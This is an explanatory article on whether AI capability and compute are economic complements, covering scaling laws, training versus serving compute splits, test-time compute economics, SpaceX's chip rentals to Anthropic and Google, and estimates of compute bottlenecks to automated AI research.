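# Complementarity between AI capability and compute in races between AI developers

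## What does it mean for AI capability and compute to be complements?

AI capability and compute are complements when a better AI model makes each extra chip worth more to the model's developer, and extra chips make a better model worth more. Capability is how well a model performs tasks. Compute is the processing that AI chips do, which people measure in operations, chips or money. This complementarity matters most for the few companies competing to build the strongest models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It affects how much each spends, and whether a company that pulls ahead has reason to spend still more.

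Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which includes the AI developer xAI) were set to invest up to $828 billion in data centers, chips and other infrastructure in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year, according to *Leading AI companies*, a tracker from the research group Epoch AI.

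A developer considers what its rivals do when it sets its budget, so economists treat the choice as a game. A developer's best response is the budget that benefits it most, given what its rivals do. In an equilibrium, every developer is playing a best response, so none would gain by changing only its own spending.

### Where the compute goes

Training compute is used to produce a model. Serving compute, also called inference compute, runs the finished model for users. Research compute is used for experiments and for running AI systems that themselves do research. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, more simply distinguish a development phase, in which people design, train and enhance a model, from a deployment phase, in which they use it. They note that a developer can run many copies of a deployed model. An improvement in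 the model therefore reaches every chip that serves it.

Published figures seldom separate compute for training, research and inference, and most combine the first two as "R&D". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's split in 2025 was about 60% R&D and 40% inference.

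Most R&D compute spending goes to something other than the final training runs that produce named products. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data generation and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

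### Scaling laws and diminishing returns

Capability increases fairly predictably with training compute. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from compute, model size and data. Korinek (2024) explains in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the amount of training data together determine how much compute a training run needs, and that the model's predictions improve in a regular way as both grow. Korinek credits the laws to Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022).

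Researchers usually measure performance by the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. A common form of the law is

loss = E + A·C^(−b)

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and b are constants that researchers fit to data. Take b = 0.1, a round number for illustration. Doubling compute then removes about 7% of the loss above the floor. The next doubling removes 7% of what remains, and it costs twice as much. To halve the loss above the floor takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the compute.

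These diminishing returns come up throughout the debate about AI races. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, think they are strong enough that even companies that scale exponentially faster than others will end up with little advantage in capability. Yet spending has kept climbing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) attributes that growth to the regularities themselves, because companies could see that more compute would produce better models and invested exponentially increasing amounts.

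The same paper also notes that a model succeeds at more benchmark tasks when it uses more compute to reason about a problem. Serving compute therefore lets a developer answer more questions and lets the model answer each question better.

### A positive cross-effect

The economic definition of complements used here goes back to Francis Edgeworth. Milgrom and Roberts (1994) state it simply in *Complementarities and Systems*, an essay on how Japanese firms organize themselves: activities are complements if doing more of one raises the return to doing more of another. When the payoff is a smooth function, this means that its mixed partial derivative is positive. For AI capability and compute, this cross-effect is positive if one more chip adds more revenue when the model is better.

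The simplest case is revenue = quality × chips, where quality is the index of capability. Other formal models use other indexes. A developer that starts with quality 1 and 100 chips earns 100.

- Doubling quality brings revenue to 200, a gain of 100.
- Doubling the chips also brings it to 200, again a gain of 100.
- Doubling both brings it to 400, a gain of 300.

The two separate gains add up to 200. The remaining 100 comes from running the better model on the additional chips, so a developer gets it only by doing both. In a business where revenue is instead 100 × quality + chips, revenue starts at 200, doubling either input adds 100, and doubling both adds 200. Both inputs are valuable in that business, but neither affects the other's value.

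Milgrom and Roberts point out that complementarity is symmetric: if better models raise the value of chips, then chips must raise the value of better models, by the same cross-effect. They also show that two changes can each be unprofitable alone but profitable together. Suppose that doubling model quality and doubling the number of chips each cost 120. Either step alone loses 20, so a developer who tested them one at a time would take neither. Both together cost 240 and bring in 300, for a profit of 60.

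When capability and compute are complements, a developer responds more strongly to changes such as a fall in chip prices. If chips become cheaper, the developer buys more of them. Having more chips raises the return to model quality, so the developer improves the model, which in turn raises the return to chips. The developer ends up buying more chips than it would have with quality held fixed.

Capability and compute can be complements without increasing returns to scale. If revenue equals quality × chips, returns are increasing, because doubling both inputs quadruples revenue. If revenue is instead the square root of that product, doubling both inputs exactly doubles it, say from 10 to 20. Doubling only one input adds about 4.1, so the two separate doublings add about 8.3 in total, less than the 10 gained from doubling both together.

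### Easy substitution does not rule it out

Many economists define "complements" differently, using the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input replaces another. When σ is below 1, a shortage of either input limits output however much there is of the other, and economists call the inputs complements. They call them substitutes when σ is above 1. Stern (2008), in *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity*, traces part of the confusion to 1934, when John Hicks and Roy Allen tried to replace the test based on cross-effects with one based on substitution and changed the names of their measures more than once.

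The two ideas have an exact connection in the case of two inputs and constant returns, where doubling both inputs doubles output. Write F for output, K and L for the inputs, F_K and F_L for what one more unit of each adds, and F_KL for the cross-effect. Then

F_KL = F_K·F_L / (σF)

HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, a reference page by Gonçalo Fonseca, derives this and notes that Hicks first introduced σ in essentially this form in 1932. Under constant returns, the output added by another unit of K depends only on the ratio of K to L. More L makes K relatively scarce, and because K has diminishing returns, another unit of K then adds more. The cross-effect is therefore positive whenever both inputs are useful and σ is finite. A high σ makes it small but never negative.

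The table shows this for a standard family of production functions that weight the inputs equally. Both inputs and the output start at 100.

| σ | Gain from doubling one input | Gain from doubling both | Excess over two separate gains | Ceiling on output if only one input grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 100 | 33 | 200 |
| 1 | 41 | 100 | 17 | none |
| 2 | 46 | 100 | 9 | none |
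| infinite | 50 | 100 | 0 | none |

At σ = 2, a producer can do without one of the inputs, and the joint gain is still larger than the sum of the separate gains. The last column changes at σ = 1. Below that value, adding more of one input eventually achieves almost nothing. The size of σ therefore matters a great deal for AI research because it helps determine whether scarce chips could stall progress, while the sign of the cross-effect is often not in dispute.

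Capability and serving compute are plausibly both substitutes and complements. On some tasks, a weaker model can substitute for a stronger one by using more compute to reason for longer. Each chip may still earn more when it runs the stronger model, which would make capability and compute complements.

The identity assumes constant returns, but revenue may not have them. Suppose revenue is proportional to output raised to a power θ below 1, because customers pay less for each additional unit. The cross-effect is then positive only if σ is less than 1/(1 − θ), which is 2 when θ = 0.5. Above that limit, a better model lowers the value of another chip, because the developer can already do most of the work that customers will pay for and needs fewer chips to do it. Whether capability and compute are complements therefore depends partly on demand, not just on the technology.

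### What rivals do is a separate matter

So far we have discussed one developer's own inputs, whereas strategic complements and strategic substitutes describe a relation between competitors. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer coined the terms in their 1985 paper *Multimarket Oligopoly* to distinguish cases where more aggressive play by one firm raises its competitors' marginal profitability from cases where it lowers it. Two developers' budgets are strategic complements if higher spending by one raises the other's best level of spending, and strategic substitutes if it lowers it.

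A developer can have strong complementarity in its own production and still face strategic substitutes in the market. Suppose two developers sell the same service, and each produces quality × chips units of it. If their outputs are x and y, and the price is a − x − y, where a is a constant, then one more unit brings the first developer a − 2x − y in extra revenue. Each unit the rival adds lowers this by 1, so the first developer does best to produce less, even though quality and chips still multiply each other in its production.

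Whether firms are strategic complements or substitutes can depend on the demand curve. Bulow and colleagues show that firms competing on quantity can be strategic complements when demand has constant elasticity, meaning that a 1% change in price always changes sales by the same percentage. In a contest for a prize, such as the rewards of having the best model, whether they are complements or substitutes can also depend on who is ahead. So even if better AI models make chips more valuable, concluding that developers push each other to spend more requires an economic model of the market.

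### Past compute and present compute

Capability and compute are less separate than complements such as land and labor, because developers produce capability largely by using compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that increases in training compute account for most of the advance at the frontier, with modest contributions from shared algorithmic progress and from techniques particular to one developer. Compute is not the only factor, since the same study finds that developers can differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need to reach a given capability. Still, a model's capability comes largely from past compute, so complementarity between capability and serving compute links the chips a developer used in the past with those it uses now.

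Because of this link, training budgets can grow rapidly despite diminishing returns to training, if the fleet of serving chips grows too and there is demand for what it produces. Suppose that each doubling of training compute raises quality by 7%. That improvement is worth as much as 70 more chips to a developer with 1,000 serving chips, and as much as 70,000 more to a developer with a million. The next doubling of training compute costs twice as much as the last one, but if the serving fleet has also doubled in the meantime, the return on that spending is at least as high.

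On any given day, though, training and serving compete for the same chips. Suppose a developer has 100 chips, quality equals the number of chips used for training, and total value equals quality times the number of chips used for serving. An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, while moving ten chips from serving to training gives 60 × 40 = 2,400. Each use makes the other more valuable, but moving chips from an even split to either use lowers total value.

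Under Milgrom and Roberts's condition, complementary choices reliably rise together only if a developer's constraints never force it to give up one to get more of the other. A fixed stock of chips forces that trade-off. With 200 chips, the best split is 100 for each use, so both uses grow when the fleet does.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet full demand, which leaves developers rationing chips among the three uses. When OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, R&D's share of it fell from more than half to about half. R&D still ended up with at least twice the compute it had before, and serving gained even more. Complements should grow together like this when more chips become available, although a company with a great deal of new money might have expanded both anyway.

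## Why does a better model make more serving compute worth buying?

A developer trains a model once and can run copies of it on as many chips as the developer can get, so any improvement to the model reaches every copy. Epoch AI argues that no company could justify spending as much on training one person as developers now spend on training one model, because nobody can copy the person.

### Train once, deploy many

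Let K be the compute that a developer has, T the part it uses for training and S the part it uses for serving, so that T + S = K. Suppose that

output = T^a · S

where a is a positive constant. The index of capability here is T^a, the output from each unit of serving compute. Output is proportional to S because twice as many copies of a model do twice as much work. Epoch AI derives the formula from that proportionality and one more assumption: a developer can multiply training compute by some factor x, divide serving compute by x^a, and still get the same output.

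An extra unit of serving compute adds T^a to output, and an extra unit of training compute adds a·T^(a−1)·S. These are equal at the best split, since otherwise the developer could raise output by moving chips from one use to the other. Setting them equal gives T = aS, so the best share for training is a/(1 + a). If the developer keeps that share as its total compute K grows, output rises in proportion to K^(1+a).

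If a = 0.5, a third of the chips go to training. A developer with 300 chips uses 100 for training and 200 for serving, so its output is √100 × 200 = 2,000. With 600 chips, it uses 200 and 400, and its output is about 5,657, or 2.83 times as much. If it had kept the old model and put all 300 new chips into serving, its output would have reached only 5,000.

Training has diminishing returns in this example, since doubling training compute T improves the model by only 41%. Compute as a whole still has increasing returns. Doubling both training and serving compute more than doubles output, because twice as many serving chips would double output even with the old model, and the better model increases it further. The cross-effect is also positive, because another serving chip adds T^a to output, and this amount grows with T. The elasticity of substitution between training and serving compute is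 exactly 1.

Epoch AI estimates that a is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If a is 1, half of all compute should go to training, and doubling total compute quadruples output. OpenAI's roughly even split between R&D and inference in 2025 fits that value but supports it only weakly, because R&D compute is also used for experiments and unreleased models, and a fast-growing company trains partly for customers it does not yet have.

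Developers can trade training compute for serving compute only within limits, often a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that this limited trade-off is still enough for increasing returns if the limits are fixed bounds on the ratio of training to serving compute, because doubling both leaves that ratio unchanged. Increasing returns must eventually stop, though, because any product requires some minimum amount of compute. Even the best-trained model needs at least about one arithmetic operation to produce a word.

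### What falling prices do

Epoch AI's calculation holds prices fixed, though Epoch AI warns that rising output may lower prices and reduce the gains. The size of this effect depends on demand. If, as before, revenue is proportional to output raised to a power θ below 1, then revenue grows as K^(θ(1+a)).

| a | Best training share | Output after doubling all compute | Revenue after doubling all compute, if θ = 0.5 |
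|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 2.14 times | 1.46 times |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2.83 times | 1.68 times |
| 1 | 50% | 4 times | 2 times |

With a = 0.5, doubling compute more than doubles revenue only if θ is above two thirds. That requires a 1% price cut to raise sales by more than 3%, which is a demanding condition.

Lower prices do not change the best share of compute to use for training. A better model also still raises the revenue from another serving chip as long as θ is positive, because revenue is proportional to T^(aθ)·S^θ. The exception is a market where customers want only a fixed amount of work.

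### A monopolist that chooses its model and its sales

So far a better model has meant more work per chip. Customers may also pay more for better work. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) bases its analysis on this, but it models the developer as a monopoly and so leaves out competition for customers.

The developer sells t tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, at a price per token of

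p = ωf(q) − δt

Capability, q, is the inverse of the model's loss. The function f converts q into what customers will pay, and ω and δ are positive constants. A better model raises the price the developer can charge for any given volume, and selling more lowers it.

Training a model with n parameters on d tokens of data takes about 6nd operations, and producing t tokens for customers takes about 2nt. If a dollar buys E operations, the total cost is (6nd + 2nt)/E. The developer should keep selling until the revenue from one more token, ωf(q) − 2δt, has fallen to the cost of producing it, 2n/E. The best sales volume is therefore

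t* = (ωf(q) − 2n/E) / (2δ)

Higher quality raises the first term, so the developer sells more tokens and needs more serving compute to produce them. Suppose ωf(q) is 10, each token costs 2 to produce, and δ is 1. The developer sells 4 tokens at a price of 6 and earns 16 before paying for training. If it trains a model twice as large, each token costs 4 to produce, but ωf(q) rises to 14. The developer then sells 5 tokens at a price of 9 and earns 25 before paying for training. Its serving bill rises from 8 to 20, partly because it sells more tokens and partly because each token costs more to produce. If the larger model had raised ωf(q) by less than 2, the developer would have sold fewer than 4 tokens.

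The same cross-effect means that a developer with large sales gains more from improving its model, because the higher price applies to every token it sells.

### Does the model justify current training budgets?

How much to spend on training depends on how f behaves, which Hao and Merrill describe with a parameter γ. At γ = −1, what customers will pay rises linearly with quality. At γ = 0, it rises with the logarithm of quality, so each doubling of quality adds the same amount. When γ is above zero, it levels off towards a ceiling. In their model, quality grows roughly as the 0.3 power of model size if data grows in proportion, so doubling quality takes about ten times the parameters, ten times the data and a hundred times the compute.

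The paper then derives that, as hardware improves, the best training budget can grow at most as E^1.86 when γ = −1, at most in proportion to E when γ = 0, and more slowly when γ is higher. Cheaper compute can thus raise total spending on training, because it makes a larger model worth building. This holds only while data is plentiful. If the developer has already used all the data it can get, a larger model brings no benefit, and better hardware only reduces the cost of training.

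To compare the model with actual spending, Hao and Merrill use Epoch AI's May 2026 estimates that training compute was growing fivefold a year, hardware efficiency 1.37-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. At γ = 0, which they consider a reasonable default, their bound on growth is 4.11-fold a year, so they conclude that current spending is growing too fast to maximize profit. The bound reaches fivefold at γ ≈ −0.77, where demand shows only slightly diminishing returns to quality.

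This comparison mixes units, since the bound applies to dollars and the fivefold growth is in operations. Each dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations as it did the year before, so spending has grown only about 3.65-fold, below 4.11. The comparison therefore does not show overspending at γ = 0.

The conclusion probably still holds because the bound is loose, and Hao and Merrill expect that a tighter one is possible. If serving costs are small relative to prices, maximizing their profit function directly gives a best training budget at γ = 0 of αω²f(q)/(4δ), where α is the 0.3 from above. That budget rises by only a fixed amount each time quality doubles, so spending that more than triples every year soon far exceeds it. The same method gives a break-even γ of about −0.82, while the paper's own formula gives −0.62 when growth is measured in dollars. With any of these values, recent budget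 growth maximizes profit only if doubling a good model's quality raises what customers will pay by at least half.

Some people in the industry expect more than that. Hao and Merrill quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in 2025 that the socioeconomic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". They say the claim is not well defined, but accept that someone who expects AI to be exceptionally transformative might choose a γ below −1, outside the range they study. Their model also leaves out any effect of better AI on research itself.

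### Using more compute for each answer

A model can improve a single answer by writing out intermediate reasoning, or by producing many attempts from which software selects the best. The compute used this way is called test-time compute, and it can partly replace training. Ord (2025) reports in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that ten times as much compute on a task often helps as much as three to ten times as much pre-training, the first and largest stage of training on text. Ord's rule of thumb is about five times. By that rule, ten times the training compute reduces the compute needed for an answer of the same quality by a factor of about 27, which corresponds to an exponent a of about 1.4 in the formula T^a·S.

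A developer pays for training once but for reasoning on every answer, so whether more training or longer reasoning is cheaper depends on how many answers it sells. Suppose a = 1 and customers begin to ask a hundred times as many questions. To supply answers of the same quality at the lowest total cost, the developer should use ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much for each answer. Total serving compute still grows tenfold, because there are a hundred times as many answers. So although training and test-time compute are substitutes within each answer, a developer with growing demand should buy more compute for both training and serving.

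On some tasks, a weak model also cannot catch up by reasoning for longer. Ord notes that test-time compute helps most where people can check a solution objectively, or where the task would take a person a long time. Many techniques reach a plateau, after which extra serving compute has no value until researchers improve the model or the technique, so capability and compute are complements there in the strict sense.

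Ord's main economic argument is that test-time compute weakens economies of scale. Selling access to a language model has resembled selling software, with a large cost at the start and a small one for each additional customer. This rewards companies that keep prices low and attract very many customers, and it tends to leave only a few companies in the market. Suppose training costs 1,000 and serving costs 1 per customer. A developer with 1,000 customers has an average cost of 2 per customer, while a rival with 100 customers has an average of 11. If both instead spend 100 on training and 10 per customer on longer reasoning, their average costs are 10.1 and 11, so the small developer can nearly match the large one.

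Longer reasoning also reduces the number of tasks a given stock of chips can handle. Ord points out that if developers reach a new level of capability by using a hundred times as much compute per answer, they can at first apply it to only 1% as many tasks as if they had reached it through pre-training. They will want many more serving chips, but each chip will contribute less than the train-once formula implies.

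Ord was writing when pre-training seemed to be stalling, and describes a scenario in which nearly all further growth goes into deployment. Hao and Merrill cite fivefold annual growth in training compute, which suggests this has not happened. Developers can also use long reasoning during training to produce high-quality data for the next model. They then pay for the reasoning once and spread the cost over all their customers, which restores the economies of scale.

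### When longer answers benefit only the seller

A developer may profit from using more compute per answer even when the customer benefits little. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies providers that have already trained their models and compete by choosing how much compute to use on a task. Providers charge in proportion to compute and earn a margin on it, so they make more on each sale when they use more. Customers weigh answer quality against price.

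In the paper's opening example, a provider can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1, and it sets its price 25% above cost. Customers value each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, so the 20 extra points are worth $0.40 to them but cost $0.75 to produce. The cheaper mode is therefore better for society. But the provider chooses the expensive mode because it raises profit per sale from about $0.06 to $0.25, and the only rival is so much worse that customers stay in either case.

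Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that the game always has an equilibrium. If customers always choose the best value, the provider that can offer the highest value serves them all, and it uses as much compute as it can while still beating the best offer any rival could make. A provider with a larger lead in capability can therefore use more compute that customers would rather not pay for. This is a second reason a better model makes serving compute worth buying, although in this case the seller benefits.

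The researchers simulated such markets with small open models on school mathematics problems. With nine models that do not use extended reasoning, customers and providers together lost 16% of the achievable total benefit at equilibrium. With three small reasoning models, they lost only about 0.6%. The researchers propose an auction in which providers bid for each task on quality and price, and the winner's payment depends on how far its offer beats the second-best. In the nine-model market, this auction cut attempts per question from 16 to 2 and raised total benefit by 25%.

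These results depend on an assumed 25% margin and on charging by the token. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee for unlimited use has the opposite incentive, because whatever it saves on compute is profit.

### SpaceX rents out its chips

If chips earn more when they run a better model, a company with a weaker model should sometimes rent its chips to a company with a stronger one. Suppose a chip would earn $3 a month with the weaker model and $5 with the stronger. Any monthly rent between $3 and $5 would then leave both companies better off.

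SpaceX, whose AI business develops the Grok models, made two such deals in 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at two data center sites, Colossus and Colossus II, according to SpaceX's May prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The payments total nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). In June, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to a filing (cited in Huxiu, *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元*, 2026).

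The Anthropic deal soon grew. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, and up to $120.5 billion in total, according to a comparison of the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

*The Warring States Period*, an investor's essay on the leading AI companies, gives an explanation of the deals that is consistent with complementarity. SpaceX had spare chips because earlier versions of Grok were no longer competitive, while Anthropic was short of chips. Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote that the Colossus chips would be for inference, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). Anthropic buys more expensive short-term compute when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put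 the bill at $5.0 billion for one quarter.

The prices also suggest that the renters had valuable uses for the chips. Google's payments come to about $8,400 per chip per month. A reader commenting on *The Warring States Period* estimates that this is four times the normal rate in a long-term contract. But the Google deal is weaker evidence about models, because Google also rents computing power to other companies and may not use the chips for its own AI.

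Other explanations for the rentals have little to do with Grok's quality. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble using its first Colossus site. Engineers were delayed in linking it to two other campuses more than ten miles away, its network was aging, and it mixed several generations of chips. Huxiu adds that Grok's pre-training team had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five within a year, which would leave chips idle however good the last model was.

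The technical faults mainly explain why SpaceX did not train at the site. Serving is much easier to spread across locations than training, as Ord notes, so with enough demand for Grok, the company could probably have used many of the chips to serve it.

SpaceX also needed money. Its AI segment had an operating loss of $2.469 billion in one quarter, which the rent would help offset before the company's stock market listing, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX said in its filing, quoted in WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* (2026), that it had enough capacity for its own models and its customers, and that a "dual monetization strategy" gave it more ways to earn a return. It was training Grok 5 at Colossus II at the same time.

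If SpaceX had enough chips for Grok, another chip was worth little to it for that use, while Anthropic was willing to pay a high price. This is consistent with complementarity between capability and serving compute, but Grok may have lacked users for other reasons, such as weaker sales to businesses. Better evidence may come if Grok improves, because complementarity implies that SpaceX should then want some of its chips back. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has said that it might reclaim them. Under the October terms, either side can give 90 days' notice on the first of the two agreements from January 2027, and on the second from March.

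## Does more capable AI raise the return to research compute?

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. A more capable model may therefore raise the value of research chips as well as serving chips. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the speed of progress as

dF/dt = φ(F)·(xK)^ε

where F is capability, K is the developer's total compute, x is the share it spends on improving capability, and ε is a positive constant. The function φ(F) gives the research productivity of a model with capability F. Gan's capability index runs from 0, for an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

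One more unit of research compute adds ε·φ(F)·(xK)^(ε−1) to the speed of progress. This amount rises with F whenever φ does, so the cross-effect is then positive. In Gan's calibration, ε is 1/2 and φ rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. Quadrupling research compute then doubles the speed of progress at every level of capability, but the absolute gain is larger when the model is better. If the speed is 1 at F = 0, quadrupling compute adds 1. At F = 1, the speed starts at 10, so the same increase adds 10.

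The two effects multiply over time. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the developer needs 18 months to raise capability from 0 to 1. In that time, compute grows eightfold, which makes research 2.8 times as fast, and better models speed it up another tenfold, for a total speedup of about 28-fold. The developer covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months. These numbers illustrate one scenario, and Gan does not estimate them from data.

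Better models do research faster, but the remaining ideas are harder to find. The function φ combines both effects and rises only if the first is stronger. φ also depends on the measure of capability, because an index can make late gains look small. The value of the gains is what matters for a developer's budget.

### Compute and cognitive labor

Gan's equation does not show how AI speeds up research. Economists often treat research as a combination of compute, which runs experiments, and cognitive labor, which people or AI systems supply by designing and interpreting them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a function with a constant elasticity of substitution σ:

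R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here R is research effort, K is now only the compute for experiments, L is cognitive labor, and γ is the weight on compute. Once an AI can do a human researcher's job, L equals the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers, which is A·S/c. A is the quality of the developer's algorithms, S is the compute that runs AI researchers, and c is the compute each AI researcher needs when A is 1. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers.

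As with any constant-returns function, more labor raises the return to compute at any finite σ, but the size of the effect depends heavily on σ. In the table, both inputs have equal weight, research effort starts at 1, and cognitive labor then increases 100-fold.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labor | Gain from doubling compute, original labor | Gain from doubling compute, 100 times the labor |
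|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 0.46 | 2.3 |

At σ = 0.5, a hundred times the labor only doubles research effort, because there are too few chips to test all the ideas. Doubling compute then nearly doubles effort again. At σ = 2, the same increase in labor raises effort thirtyfold, and doubling compute then adds just 8%. A developer would then gain more from using new chips to run more AI researchers than from using them to run more experiments.

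Much of the interest in σ comes from a debate about a "software intelligence explosion", a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress without more chips. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, an explosion requires each improvement in algorithms to make the next one so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers. They find this condition fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible under weaker conditions.

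### Two estimates from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded to prices. A company that keeps its research costs down uses more compute per researcher when researchers become more expensive relative to compute. If a 1% rise in that relative price leads to 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. They assembled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that compute and labor are easy to substitute.

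Their second specification replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which they measure as research compute divided by training compute. They reason that an idea for a very large model may need to be tested on a large model, so each experiment takes more compute as models grow. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

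The estimates conflict because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. Companies bought far more compute per researcher as its price fell, as they would if compute and labor were substitutes. But they also kept paying for near-frontier experiments instead of replacing them with labor, which suggests that the two are complements.

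The data are not enough to show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The second regression also controls for training compute, so it can detect only how headcount moved with relative prices. Whitfill and Wu note that if the first specification were right, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate. That test is also weak, because any error in the training figures appears on both sides of the equation.

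Later figures also cast doubt on the one-third ratio. Denain and Wu's estimate for 2024 implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D as on final training runs, although their definition of training is narrower. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but a change in it over the decade could bias both estimates.

### Are compute bottlenecks weaker than they look?

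Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) cites economists' estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, that range from about 0.45 to 0.87 in other industries. With equal weights on compute and labor, the lowest estimate implies that unlimited AI labor could speed up AI progress at most about twofold, and the highest implies a limit of about a hundredfold. Epoch AI had used an estimate of 0.7 from US manufacturing, which implies a limit of about sixfold.

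Davidson considers any ceiling below ten implausible. With abundant and very capable labor, a developer could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop failing ones early and optimize all its software. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

The economic estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could raise it by several orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. They also mostly cover short periods, and over longer ones companies find ways to use whichever input has become abundant. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks.

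Davidson also argues that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Better AI then raises the return to research compute even if it adds no labor, as long as there is enough labor to use the extra experiments.

One objection, which underlies Whitfill and Wu's second specification, is that developers may need experiments close to the size of their largest models, and better algorithms do not let them run more of these. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years earlier, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

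That reply shows that researchers can manage with fewer large experiments, but not that they can manage with very few. OpenAI's 2024 R&D budget still far exceeded the cost of its final training runs. The number of researchers also grew over the decade, which may have partly made up for having fewer experiments.

Davidson concedes that a sceptic can also accept a low ceiling. Machine learning is an empirical field, and if each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last, progress with fixed compute will eventually slow, no matter how well researchers design their experiments. Davidson's view of the ceiling is based partly on conversations with AI researchers, so different conversations might have led to a different number.

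Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow progress until cognitive labor had grown about 100,000-fold, but could slow it a lot after that. Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance of a large software explosion, meaning a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

### Capability and efficiency

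A better AI model can do new kinds of research work and do familiar work with less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates these two effects. It defines "capability" as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" as the output per unit of compute on those tasks, so doing a task better counts as efficiency. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61, and people do the tasks that AI cannot.

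The table uses Tadepalli's formula for research output. Human researchers supply one unit of labor, and the chips that run AI researchers initially supply ten.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Efficiency | Research output | Output with twice the chips | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 1 | 11.0 | 20.1 | 9.1 |
| 90% | 2 | 20.1 | 35.3 | 15.2 |

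Doubling the number of chips is worth more than 18 times as much when AI can do 90% of the tasks as when it can do 50%, so capability and compute are strong complements here.

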